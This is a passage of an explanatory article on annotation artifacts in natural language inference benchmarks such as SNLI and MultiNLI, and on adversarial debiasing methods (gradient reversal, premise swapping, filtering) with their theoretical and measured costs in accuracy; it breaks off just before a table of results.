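# Adversarial debiasing of NLP benchmarks: what it costs in accuracy and whether models generalise better

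## Annotation artifacts and the two adversarial remedies

Adversarial debiasing is a family of methods for stopping a language model from exploiting accidental patterns in the data used to train and test it. The methods come from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. Progress in NLP depends heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A high score on a benchmark should indicate some ability, such as drawing an inference from a sentence. In 2018, several research groups found that simple models could do surprisingly well on the most popular inference benchmarks when shown only half of each question.

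"Bias" here means a pattern in a dataset, not social prejudice. Debiasing is any change to the training or the data meant to stop a model from relying on such a pattern. It often lowers the model's score on the benchmark's own test questions, and that lower score is harder to interpret than it first appears.

### The tasks and their datasets

Most of this research concerns natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The label for the last case is "neutral". The standard dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed photo captions to about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for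 small paid tasks. For each caption a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. The workers never saw the photo itself. Their instructions contained this example:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Entailed hypothesis | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral hypothesis | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
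| Contradicting hypothesis | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

SNLI holds about 570,000 sentence pairs, 10,000 of them for testing. Its labels are mostly sound. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, the majority label matched the writer's intended label 91.2% of the time.

Photo captions are a narrow kind of text, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built a broader successor, MultiNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 433,000 pairs cover ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. The training data and the "matched" test set draw on five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set draws on the other five. The collection method stayed much the same. A worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

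Commonsense benchmarks often use a different format, in which the model picks the more plausible of two answers. The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) has 1,000 such items. In one, the premise is "The man broke his toe", and the model must choose whether the cause was that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot.

### How the artifacts came to light

If inference requires both the premise and the hypothesis, a classifier that sees only hypotheses should do no better than one that always guesses the most common label, which scores about 34% on the SNLI test set. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% by training fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a sentence, on SNLI hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 69.0%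 with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% with Naive Bayes, a simpler method that combines the evidence of individual words.

| Dataset | Source | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Tsuchiya | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
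| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Gururangan and colleagues | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| SICK | Tsuchiya | 56.7% | 56.7% |

Like SNLI, SICK (last row) takes its sentences from Flickr captions, but its makers derived the sentences from the originals with hand-written rules instead of asking workers to invent them. Tsuchiya suspected that this difference explains why the hypothesis alone reveals so little about the label in SICK.

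Gururangan and colleagues named the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts. An artifact is a trace of how someone wrote the example, and it predicts the label without the task being done. One way to find artifacts is to count how often a word goes with a label. For a word w and a label l, Poliak and colleagues computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of hypotheses containing w that carry the label l. With three balanced labels, an uninformative word should come out near one third. Many do not. Román Jaimes (2025) made similar counts for two-word phrases in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. In the SNLI training data "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, and 86% of those hypotheses are contradictions.

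This is probably because workers needed a quick way to write a false caption. Flickr photos mostly show people doing things, so saying that someone is asleep contradicts most of them, and a sentence with "nobody" contradicts almost any premise. Gururangan and colleagues found similar habits for the other labels. For entailed sentences, workers used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. For neutral ones, they added an unverifiable purpose or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad". The example in the instructions may have encouraged some of this, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

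The classifier reaches 67% by using many weak and moderately strong clues. Even the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2% of contradictions. Some clues are not individual words. Neutral hypotheses, for instance, tend to be long, and half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, also found that patterns with gaps in them can help predict the label, such as a sentence that opens with "A", continues with any two words and ends in "outdoors".

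Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written ones. GPT-4 often used "swimming in a pool" as a contradiction, and the phrase occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated.

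### What a partial-input model can tell us

A hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input model, which sees only part of each example. Researchers use such models to measure how much that part reveals about the answer. For commonsense questions, the equivalent model sees the answer choices without the premise. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that such a model scores 59.6% on COPA, where guessing would score 50%.

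A high score from a partial-input model shows that the part contains usable information, but that information need not be an artifact. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined includes hypotheses stating that some participant in an event was sentient. Without the premise, their model correctly classified this as true of "experts" and false of "the campaign". That reflects knowledge about the world, though not inference from a premise. Similarly, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that recent reasoning models sometimes succeed on answer choices alone by recalling facts or eliminating options.

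Low scores also need careful interpretation. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, offers a hypothesis-only check as evidence that it is robust to simple artifacts. Two versions of Google's Gemma model had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. But if the F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" gets only about 17%. A score in the twenties could therefore come from a model that defaults to one answer when it has no premise, whether or not the dataset has artifacts that a trained classifier could learn.

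Even if the hypotheses in a dataset contain clues to the label, a model that is given both sentences might not use them. Tsuchiya tested this by replacing every premise word with an "unknown word" symbol in the input to two trained NLI models. The models still got 54.1% and 48.6% of the test set right, so at least part of their performance did not depend on the premise.

### Original data, new data and hard examples

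The original test data are held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data, so they contain the same artifacts. A model that has learned these artifacts therefore benefits from them at test time too. Annotation artifacts are one kind of shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but may not do so elsewhere.

New data come from another source or are built so that the shortcut is absent or misleading. Different subject matter is not enough. MultiNLI's mismatched test set covers unfamiliar genres, but the same procedure produced its hypotheses, and a hypothesis-only model does almost as well on it as on the matched set. A failure on new data may also have causes other than artifacts. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM, a leading NLI model of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI and 60.7% when trained on MultiNLI. SNLI's captions differ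 from MultiNLI's texts in vocabulary, style and length, any of which could contribute to the gap.

Researchers can also divide the original test set. Gururangan and colleagues called an example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right, and hard if it did not. The hard examples, about a third of the SNLI test set, are known as SNLI-hard. In their tests, three strong NLI models that saw both sentences scored between 92% and 94% on the easy subset and between 69% and 73% on the hard one.

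SNLI-hard is convenient because it keeps SNLI's premises and labelling procedure. But artifacts missed by fastText, the classifier that defined the subset, can remain in it, and some of its examples may be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts. Liu and colleagues use a different definition, counting an example as hard only if every telltale pattern in its hypothesis points to a wrong label. BERT scored 71.2% on their hard subset and 80.3% on SNLI-hard, so "hard" scores from different papers are not interchangeable.

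A challenge set goes further and builds examples on which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. The best known for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. For example:

- Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
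- Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.

HANS tests whether models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all occur in it. McCoy and colleagues generated its 30,000 examples from templates, and the assumption gives the wrong answer in half of them. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, nearly always answered "entailment". On the half where that was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

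The MultiNLI training data gave models little evidence against the word-overlap assumption. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples there that fit it and 261 that contradict it. Unlike the clues "nobody" and "sleeping", this shortcut requires a model to see both sentences, so a method that removes clues from the hypothesis alone could work perfectly without changing the HANS score.

### Two remedies

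One remedy changes how the model is trained. A typical NLI model has an encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers called a representation, and a classifier, which predicts the label from the representations. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, added a second, adversarial classifier trained to predict the label from the hypothesis representation alone. Training adjusts the encoder to improve the main classifier's predictions and worsen the adversarial classifier's. It does the latter through gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversarial classifier's training signal before it reaches the encoder. Ideally, the encoder keeps the information needed to compare the hypothesis with the premise and discards whatever reveals the label by itself.

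The other remedy, adversarial filtering, changes the data by removing or replacing the examples that a chosen model answers too easily. Researchers then train or test on the rest. AFLite, a widely used filtering algorithm, repeats the removal over many rounds. Gururangan and colleagues considered a simple version, keeping only the hard training examples, and saw two problems with it. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it becomes a new artifact. The easy examples also teach things a model ought to know, such as that a dog is an animal. An artifact does not make an example wrong. "Nobody is doing tricks" does contradict a premise about a man doing tricks on a skateboard, and the problem is how often such sentences have the same label.

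"Adversarial training" has another common meaning in NLP, and the two are easy to confuse. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) uses the term for adding altered examples to the training data, with either changed wording or small shifts in the numbers that represent the words, so that the model's answer stays the same when someone swaps in a synonym. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained models with provable resistance to such swaps in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* and tested them on SNLI and other data. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) is a more recent example of this work.

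A model can be robust to synonym substitution and still rely on annotation artifacts. For example, a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody" or "no one" will give the same answer when "man" is replaced with "guy", still without using the premise. From here on, "adversarial training" means training against a second classifier.

### A lost shortcut or a lost ability

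A debiased model that scores lower than before on the original test data may have stopped using a shortcut that the test rewarded, but it may also have lost information it needs for inference. Belinkov and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities in a footnote on the results of their adversarial experiments, after a reviewer raised the second.

The overall score cannot show whether a debiased model has lost only help from artifacts or some real ability as well. One model that Gururangan and colleagues tested got 84.7% of SNLI right, with 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones. Two debiased versions of it could both score about 80%. One might drop to 85% on the easy examples and hold steady on the hard ones, as expected if it had only lost some help from artifacts. The other might drop five points on each subset, which would mean it had also got worse where the known artifacts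 were no help. Even the first pattern is not conclusive, because losing real knowledge, such as the fact that dogs are animals, would also lower the score on easy examples.

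## What theory predicts about the loss of accuracy

### A worked example

Arithmetic shows how far a score can fall when a model stops using a shortcut and loses nothing else. Suppose that every test item offers two answers, and that a model can solve 70% of the items without the shortcut or guessing. The shortcut points to the right answer 80% of the time, both on those items and on the rest.

If the model uses the shortcut on the 30% of items it cannot otherwise solve, it scores 70 + (0.8 × 30) = 94% on the original test data. If debiasing removes the shortcut and changes nothing else, the model has to guess on those items and its score drops to 70 + (0.5 × 30) = 85%, although it can solve as many items without the shortcut as before.

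The difference in accuracy between the two versions on new data depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer. If it is right half the time, it is no better than guessing, and both versions score 85%. If it is right only 20% of the time, the version that uses it drops to 76%, while the debiased one stays at 85%.

Debiasing might also make the model worse at the task itself. If the model can now solve only 60% of the items and guesses on the rest, it scores 80% on all three kinds of data.

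| How often the shortcut is right | Uses the shortcut | Shortcut removed | Shortcut removed, understanding damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (original test data) | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| 20% | 76% | 85% | 80% |

A damaged model can still show a gain on a challenge set, as it does in the last row, where it outperforms the shortcut user. With these numbers, the undamaged model outperforms the shortcut user wherever the shortcut is right less than half the time, but the damaged model does so only where the shortcut is right less than a third of the time.

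*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that learning a spurious correlation can lower a regression model's error on test data that resembles its training data. It does not help on data where the spurious feature varies independently of the real one.

### Scores on easy and hard items

In the worked example, the easy items are those where the shortcut is right, and the hard items are those where it is wrong. The three models score as follows:

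| Model | Easy | Hard | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the shortcut | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Shortcut removed | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Shortcut removed, understanding damaged | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Losing a shortcut lowers a model's accuracy only on easy examples, so a fall on hard examples as well suggests that debiasing has damaged the model.

However, the diagnostic can miss damage. The damaged model also improves on the hard items, from 70% to 80%, because guessing is better than following a misleading shortcut. In this example, the model's understanding would have to drop from 70% of items to below 40% before its hard score fell. The unweighted average of the easy and hard scores is more sensitive to damage, because the shortcut's gains on easy items and losses on hard ones cancel out. With three labels, as in SNLI, the hard score has to count twice as much as the easy one. But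 this works only if the model understands easy and hard items equally often, which may not be true of real data.

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) tested the effect of removing a shortcut. Using celebrity photos, they trained small networks to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with and without an extra input stating whether the person wore earrings. Leaving out that input lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from about 88% to 82% for people who wore both or neither, for whom the shortcut works, and rose from about 75% to 82% for people who wore only one of the two, for whom it fails.

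NLI results do not always fit this pattern. The adversarial classifier of Belinkov and colleagues lowered accuracy more on SNLI-hard (1.8 points) than on the SNLI test set (0.7 points).

Hard subsets are also biased samples, because researchers choose the items on which a shortcut fails. Almost any change that weakens the shortcut will therefore raise the score. Mislabelled items tend to collect in these subsets too, since a shortcut's correct prediction counts as a failure when the item's label is wrong. The same problem occurs outside NLI. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests language models as judges of other models' answers, has a hard subset of the 245 items, out of 2,092, that at least one of seven judges got wrong. It describes this subset as biased by construction towards items that are difficult for those judges, and adds a second hard subset that does not depend on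 their errors.

Liu and colleagues expect an ideal unbiased model to score about the same on easy and hard items. That holds in the worked example, but not if the hard items are also difficult for other reasons. For example, Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on examples where the premise contains most or all of the hypothesis's words but does not entail it. The model got 93.6% of these examples right when they came from MultiNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS. The HANS examples also depend on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and the adverb "probably". A low HANS score can therefore reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on word overlap.

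One way to separate the two is to look at which wrong answer the model gives. *UNMASK* (2026) takes examples that have a cue but not its usual label, measures how often a model predicts that label anyway, and compares this with the rate on examples without the cue. Difficulty alone need not push the model towards that label.

### When the artifact is part of the meaning

So far, the loss of accuracy has been an assumption. There is good reason to expect some loss, because the hypothesis contains information the task needs.

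In principle, a hypothesis can reveal nothing about the label on its own and still be needed to predict it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy task in which the premise and the hypothesis are each a single letter, "a" or "b", and the premise entails the hypothesis only if the letters match. The hypothesis "a" is then entailed half the time. An adversarial classifier could not predict the label from the hypothesis alone better than chance, so adversarial training would not push the encoder to discard the letter.

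SNLI is different, because a word such as "nobody" is both an artifact that reveals the label and part of the content needed to infer it. To defeat the adversarial classifier, the encoder has to make the representation of "Nobody is doing tricks" resemble those of hypotheses with other labels. But if that representation retains no information about "nobody", the main classifier cannot detect that the sentence conflicts with a premise about a man doing tricks.

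Joshi and colleagues make this distinction precise with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

Under one definition, a feature is spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient to determine the label. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive verdict, so a model can safely ignore it. However, removing "not" from the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" can turn a contradiction into something else, so a model should use that word. It should never use the word by itself, because adding "not" to a sentence does not always create a contradiction.

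Joshi and colleagues removed two features from RoBERTa-large's representations to test the effect on accuracy. They used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a feature and then deletes the direction that the classifier relies on. Removing a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in some hypotheses barely affected accuracy. Removing word overlap caused a large drop on examples with high overlap but no entailment. The overlap shortcut fails on these examples, so removing a shortcut's feature can hurt the items that debiasing should help. However, the experiment compared only one feature of each kind, and INLP differs from gradient reversal.

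### The dispute over single-word correlations

Whether a loss of accuracy matters depends partly on which correlations a model ought to ignore, and researchers define "spurious correlation" in different ways. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, distinguish three definitions in use:

- a feature goes with a label for no apparent reason;
- a correlation does not hold in new contexts;
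- any single word goes with a label at all.

The broadest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no word should reveal anything about the label by itself. Formally, for every word x and every label y,

p(y | x) = 1 / (number of labels).

Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Their main example is "amazing", which is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones. A competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. They are concerned with whether a high score is evidence of understanding, so a lower score on the original test data does not count against their view.

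They also model how artifacts arise. A worker draws examples from an unbiased source, but when a certain word appears with one of two labels, the worker discards the example with probability r. The word then appears with the other label with probability 1 / (2 − r). Discarding half of these examples raises that probability from one half to two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not reduce it.

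In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more such words than earlier counts had, including "for" and "to", which go with the neutral label. Models learn these weaker clues. When ALBERT, another pretrained model, was given just one word, its probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the words most strongly tied to that label than for those least tied to it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that balancing single words removes too little, and that balancing everything removes too much. To show the first, they give a training set of four two-word reviews:

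| Training example | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. A model could still memorise the four pairs without learning what the words mean. It would then get "not very good" wrong, because the phrase contains "very good", and could only guess the label of "good". Removing this shortcut would require balancing pairs of words too.

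Their example of too much balancing is the XOR function, whose value is 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, but together they determine it. If researchers added examples until every pair of digits appeared equally often with both answers, the digits would no longer predict the answer at all. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would have the same effect on a text dataset.

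This is a strong argument against trying to remove every correlation, but a weaker one against the narrower condition that Gardner and colleagues propose. The XOR data meet that condition, and a model can still learn from them. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether real datasets can be balanced enough to remove the shortcuts while keeping the signal.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that such a balance would be desirable anyway. They argue that common sense includes knowing what is usually true, and that balancing this knowledge away would make models worse at understanding language. People leave most of the context unsaid, so a reader has to assume whatever is usual. Asked in 2022 who the US president was, a person would have answered Joe Biden, unless the conversation was about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Readers also assume, unless told otherwise, that people are happy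 to receive a gift and that elephants are taller than zebras.

In the worked example, they defend the model that scores 94%, as long as its fallback reflects the world and not the habits of the people who wrote the dataset. The argument is most persuasive for commonsense benchmarks, where knowing what usually happens is much of what the test should measure. It gives little reason to rely on the link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI.

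Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and that models may generalise better as a result. They object to relying on it to remove all of them. They add that a dataset could balance out the undated claim that Biden is president while still letting a model learn that he was president in 2022.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows why we cannot identify harmful correlations from word counts. In reviews such as "the pizza was delicious", the sentiment depends on the verb phrase and the adjective but not on the food. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive label even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the label. Conversely, if half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones contain a negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"), neither the negation nor the adjective predicts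 the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment.

Whether a feature correlates with the label does not show whether it affects the label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful correlation requires knowledge of the task. His model assumes that the text determines the label. In SNLI, annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and Eisenstein leaves this direction of causation for later work.

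### Formal results on removing a feature

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated the least that a model must lose if its representation contains no information at all about a feature A. For a label Y with two values, a representation that is independent of A can hold at most

H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

bits of information about the label. H measures uncertainty in bits, and Δ is the difference between the probability that Y = 1 when A = 1 and when A = 0.

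In the worked example, let A be the answer that the shortcut suggests, and suppose both answers are equally common. Then H(Y) and H(A) are both 1 and Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 bits out of 1. Accuracy cannot exceed 70%, even for a model that could understand every item, because its predictions must contain the same mix of answers whatever the shortcut suggests, while the correct answers are split 80–20 in favour of the suggested answer.

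The debiased model in the worked example scored 85% because it only had to stop using the shortcut. Its answers still tended to agree with the shortcut, as correct answers do. Removing every trace of a feature can reduce accuracy far more than ending a model's reliance on it. The limit does not apply directly to adversarial training in NLI, though, because the adversarial classifier there receives only the hypothesis representation, while the main classifier also receives the premise.

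Khani and Liang asked whether removing a feature could hurt even when the remaining features fully determine the answer and stay intact. They found that it could, because of how a model fills gaps in its training data. In their simplest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. There is a single training example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and they assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

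- Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0.
- With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Since s contains αz₂, the model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α.

The correct weight for z₂ is 2, so the model with the spurious feature is more accurate if α is between 0 and 4 and less accurate outside that range. More generally, removing the feature raises the error when its relationship to the target in the training data also holds closely enough for the kinds of variation that appear only in the test data. Khani and Liang proved that balancing does not prevent this, because removal can raise or lower the error even if the feature and the target are independent in both the training and test data.

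The proof relies on strong assumptions: a linear model, no noise and fewer training examples than features. In the proof, the feature is also a separate input that researchers can leave out, whereas an adversarial classifier acts on a learned representation in which information is mixed together. In an experiment with digit images, the accuracy gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. SNLI's training set is large, so the gap may be small there.

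Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that adversarial training, which does act on representations, can favour an encoder that still uses the unwanted feature. The adversarial classifier predicts the feature no better from this encoder than from one that does not use it, so poor predictions do not show that the feature has gone. The proof assumes that training changes only a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, but they dropped that restriction in their experiments. On MultiNLI, adversarial training against negation words reduced the model's reliance on them without ending it. When they began with a classifier that did not use negation words, adversarial training made it start relying on them.

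INLP failed in a different way. When negation was correlated with the label in the data, INLP reduced a MultiNLI classifier that had never used negation words to random guessing. A fall in accuracy after such a removal therefore does not prove that the model was using the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues used balanced data, so this problem probably does not explain their result for word overlap.

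## Adversarial classifiers in natural language inference

Belinkov and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing for NLI in two papers published in 2019. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* reports how accuracy on SNLI changed. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* reports how accurate the debiased models are on other datasets after training on SNLI. Both papers compare two methods. One trains the encoder against an adversarial classifier, and the other pairs some hypotheses with the wrong premise during training.

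### How the training works

The base model is InferSent, a standard NLI model of the time. It has one encoder for premises and another for hypotheses, each a recurrent network that turns a sentence into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The NLI classifier receives both vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product, and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. The adversarial classifier outputs probabilities for the same three labels, but receives only the hypothesis vector.

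Training repeats these steps on small batches of sentence pairs:

1. The two encoders produce a premise vector and a hypothesis vector.
2. The NLI classifier predicts the label from both vectors, and the adversarial classifier predicts it from the hypothesis vector.
3. The training program computes a loss for each classifier, which is high when the classifier gave the correct label a low probability.
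4. Each classifier's weights change so as to lower its own loss.
5. The premise encoder's weights change so as to lower the NLI loss.
6. The hypothesis encoder's weights change so as to lower the NLI loss and raise the adversarial loss.

After training, the adversarial classifier is no longer needed.

The last step uses gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). They wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another, such as photographs. They added a second classifier to predict which collection a picture came from, and trained the encoder to make that classifier fail.

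A gradient tells the training program how the loss would change if a weight increased slightly, and ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Ganin and Lempitsky placed an extra layer between the encoder and the second classifier. In the forward direction this layer passes the encoder's output on unchanged. In the backward direction it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is a positive number. For an encoder weight θ and a learning rate μ, the update becomes

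θ ← θ − μ (∂L_main/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ).

Without the minus sign in front of λ, the encoder would learn to help the second classifier.

In NLI, unlike in Ganin and Lempitsky's setting, the two classifiers predict the same label, so they often benefit from the same information. Suppose that, for some weight in the hypothesis encoder, the gradient of the NLI loss is −0.5 and that of the adversarial loss is −0.4, so that increasing the weight would help both classifiers. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.1, and the weight still increases, but at a fifth of the normal rate. With λ = 2, the combined gradient is +0.3, so the weight decreases and the encoder loses information that the NLI classifier could have used.

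*On Adversarial Removal* writes the total loss as

L = L_NLI + λ_Loss · L_Adv

and has two strength settings. λ_Loss is the weight of the adversarial loss as a whole, and λ_Enc multiplies the reversed gradient on its way to the encoder. Raising λ_Loss therefore trains the adversarial classifier harder and also puts more pressure on the encoder, while raising λ_Enc only does the second. Belinkov and colleagues tried six values of each, from 0.05 to 1.

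The method needs a hypothesis vector that contains nothing from the premise. As Liu and colleagues point out, it is harder to apply to models whose encoders exchange information between the two sentences. BERT is one such model, because it reads the premise and the hypothesis as one joined text.

### Deriving the objective from premise prediction

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* derives essentially the same loss in a different way. An ordinary NLI model learns p(y | P, H), the probability of a label y given a premise P and a hypothesis H, and it can partly succeed without using P. Belinkov and colleagues start instead from the task of predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label. Learning that "nobody" goes with contradiction doesn't help with this task, because the model is already given the hypothesis and the label and must predict the premise.

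Predicting a whole sentence is difficult, so they use Bayes' rule to rewrite the goal in terms of label probabilities:

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H).

They treat the middle term as a constant, on the assumption that the premise and the hypothesis are independent when the label is unknown. This leaves

log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H).

The first term is the usual NLI objective. The second is a penalty that grows as the label becomes easier to predict from the hypothesis alone, and the adversarial classifier supplies an estimate of it. Two settings, α and β, control the strength:

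- The encoders and the NLI classifier maximise log p(y | P, H) − α log p(y | H).
- The adversarial classifier maximises β log p(y | H).

With α = 1, the objective rewards a model only for how much the premise raises the log-probability of the correct label. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 90% after reading both sentences. If the probability based on the hypothesis alone is also 90%, the difference between the two logarithms is zero. If it is only one third, the difference is log(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or about 1.

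### Swapping in random premises

The second method estimates p(y | H) with the NLI classifier itself instead of a separate adversarial classifier. If the NLI classifier still predicts the original label after a random premise has replaced the real one, it is probably relying on the hypothesis. During training, the method therefore gives a fraction α of the pairs a premise from another example but keeps their original labels. For these pairs, it reverses the gradient to the hypothesis encoder and blocks the gradient to the premise encoder, since a random premise gives no reliable information for training it.

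The theory behind this method is weaker. It relies more on the independence assumption because it draws premises at random from the whole dataset, whereas in SNLI a hypothesis about dogs is usually paired with a premise about dogs. A reviewer also pointed out that a neutral pair may still be neutral after the swap, in which case training penalises a correct answer. The reviewer suggested swapping premises only in entailed and contradicting pairs.

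The derivation also contains an error. The method needs the logarithm of an average over random premises but computes an average of logarithms. The paper uses Jensen's inequality to present the result as a lower bound on the true objective, but the inequality makes it an upper bound, so increasing it does not guarantee that the true objective increases.

### The cost on SNLI

*On Adversarial Removal* reports these accuracies for models trained on SNLI:

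| Model | SNLI test set | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (InferSent) | 84.22% | 68.02% |
| Adversarial classifier | 83.56% | 66.27% |
| Swapped premises | 78.30% | 55.60% |

For each method, Belinkov and colleagues picked the settings that gave the best accuracy on SNLI's validation set, so these losses should be close to the smallest that the tested settings allow. At other settings, the adversarial classifier still lowered accuracy only moderately, even when they raised the strengths to 5. With swapping, accuracy dropped sharply as the share of swapped premises grew.

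Belinkov and colleagues expected accuracy to fall on the test set, where artifacts help. They suggested that it also fell on SNLI-hard because that set may still contain artifacts. A reviewer suggested instead that the hypothesis vector had lost information in general. Belinkov and colleagues replied that the lost information seemed to be mainly about artifacts, because one of the swapped-premise models predicted contradiction less often for hypotheses containing words such as "sleeping" or "nobody". However, a general loss of information could have the same effect. If the vector no longer shows that someone is asleep, the classifier has less basis for predicting contradiction, whether or not the premise justifies it.

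The scores partly support the reviewer. SNLI-hard makes up about a third of the 10,000 test examples, so the adversarially trained model made about 66 more errors than the baseline over the whole test set, about 58 of them on the hard third. Its accuracy on the easy examples hardly changed, at about 92%. With swapped premises, the model made about 590 extra errors, about 410 of them on the hard third. If a model had only lost the help of artifacts, most of its new errors would be on easy examples. The adversarial classifier's difference is so small that it could also come from the random starting weights, but this is much less likely to explain the difference with swapping.

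In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) also attribute the fall on SNLI-hard to the loss of information that the NLI task needs. Belinkov co-wrote both papers, so this partly revises the earlier view.

Liu and colleagues trained InferSent against an adversarial classifier independently and got a different pattern. These are averages over five runs, using their own easy and hard subsets:

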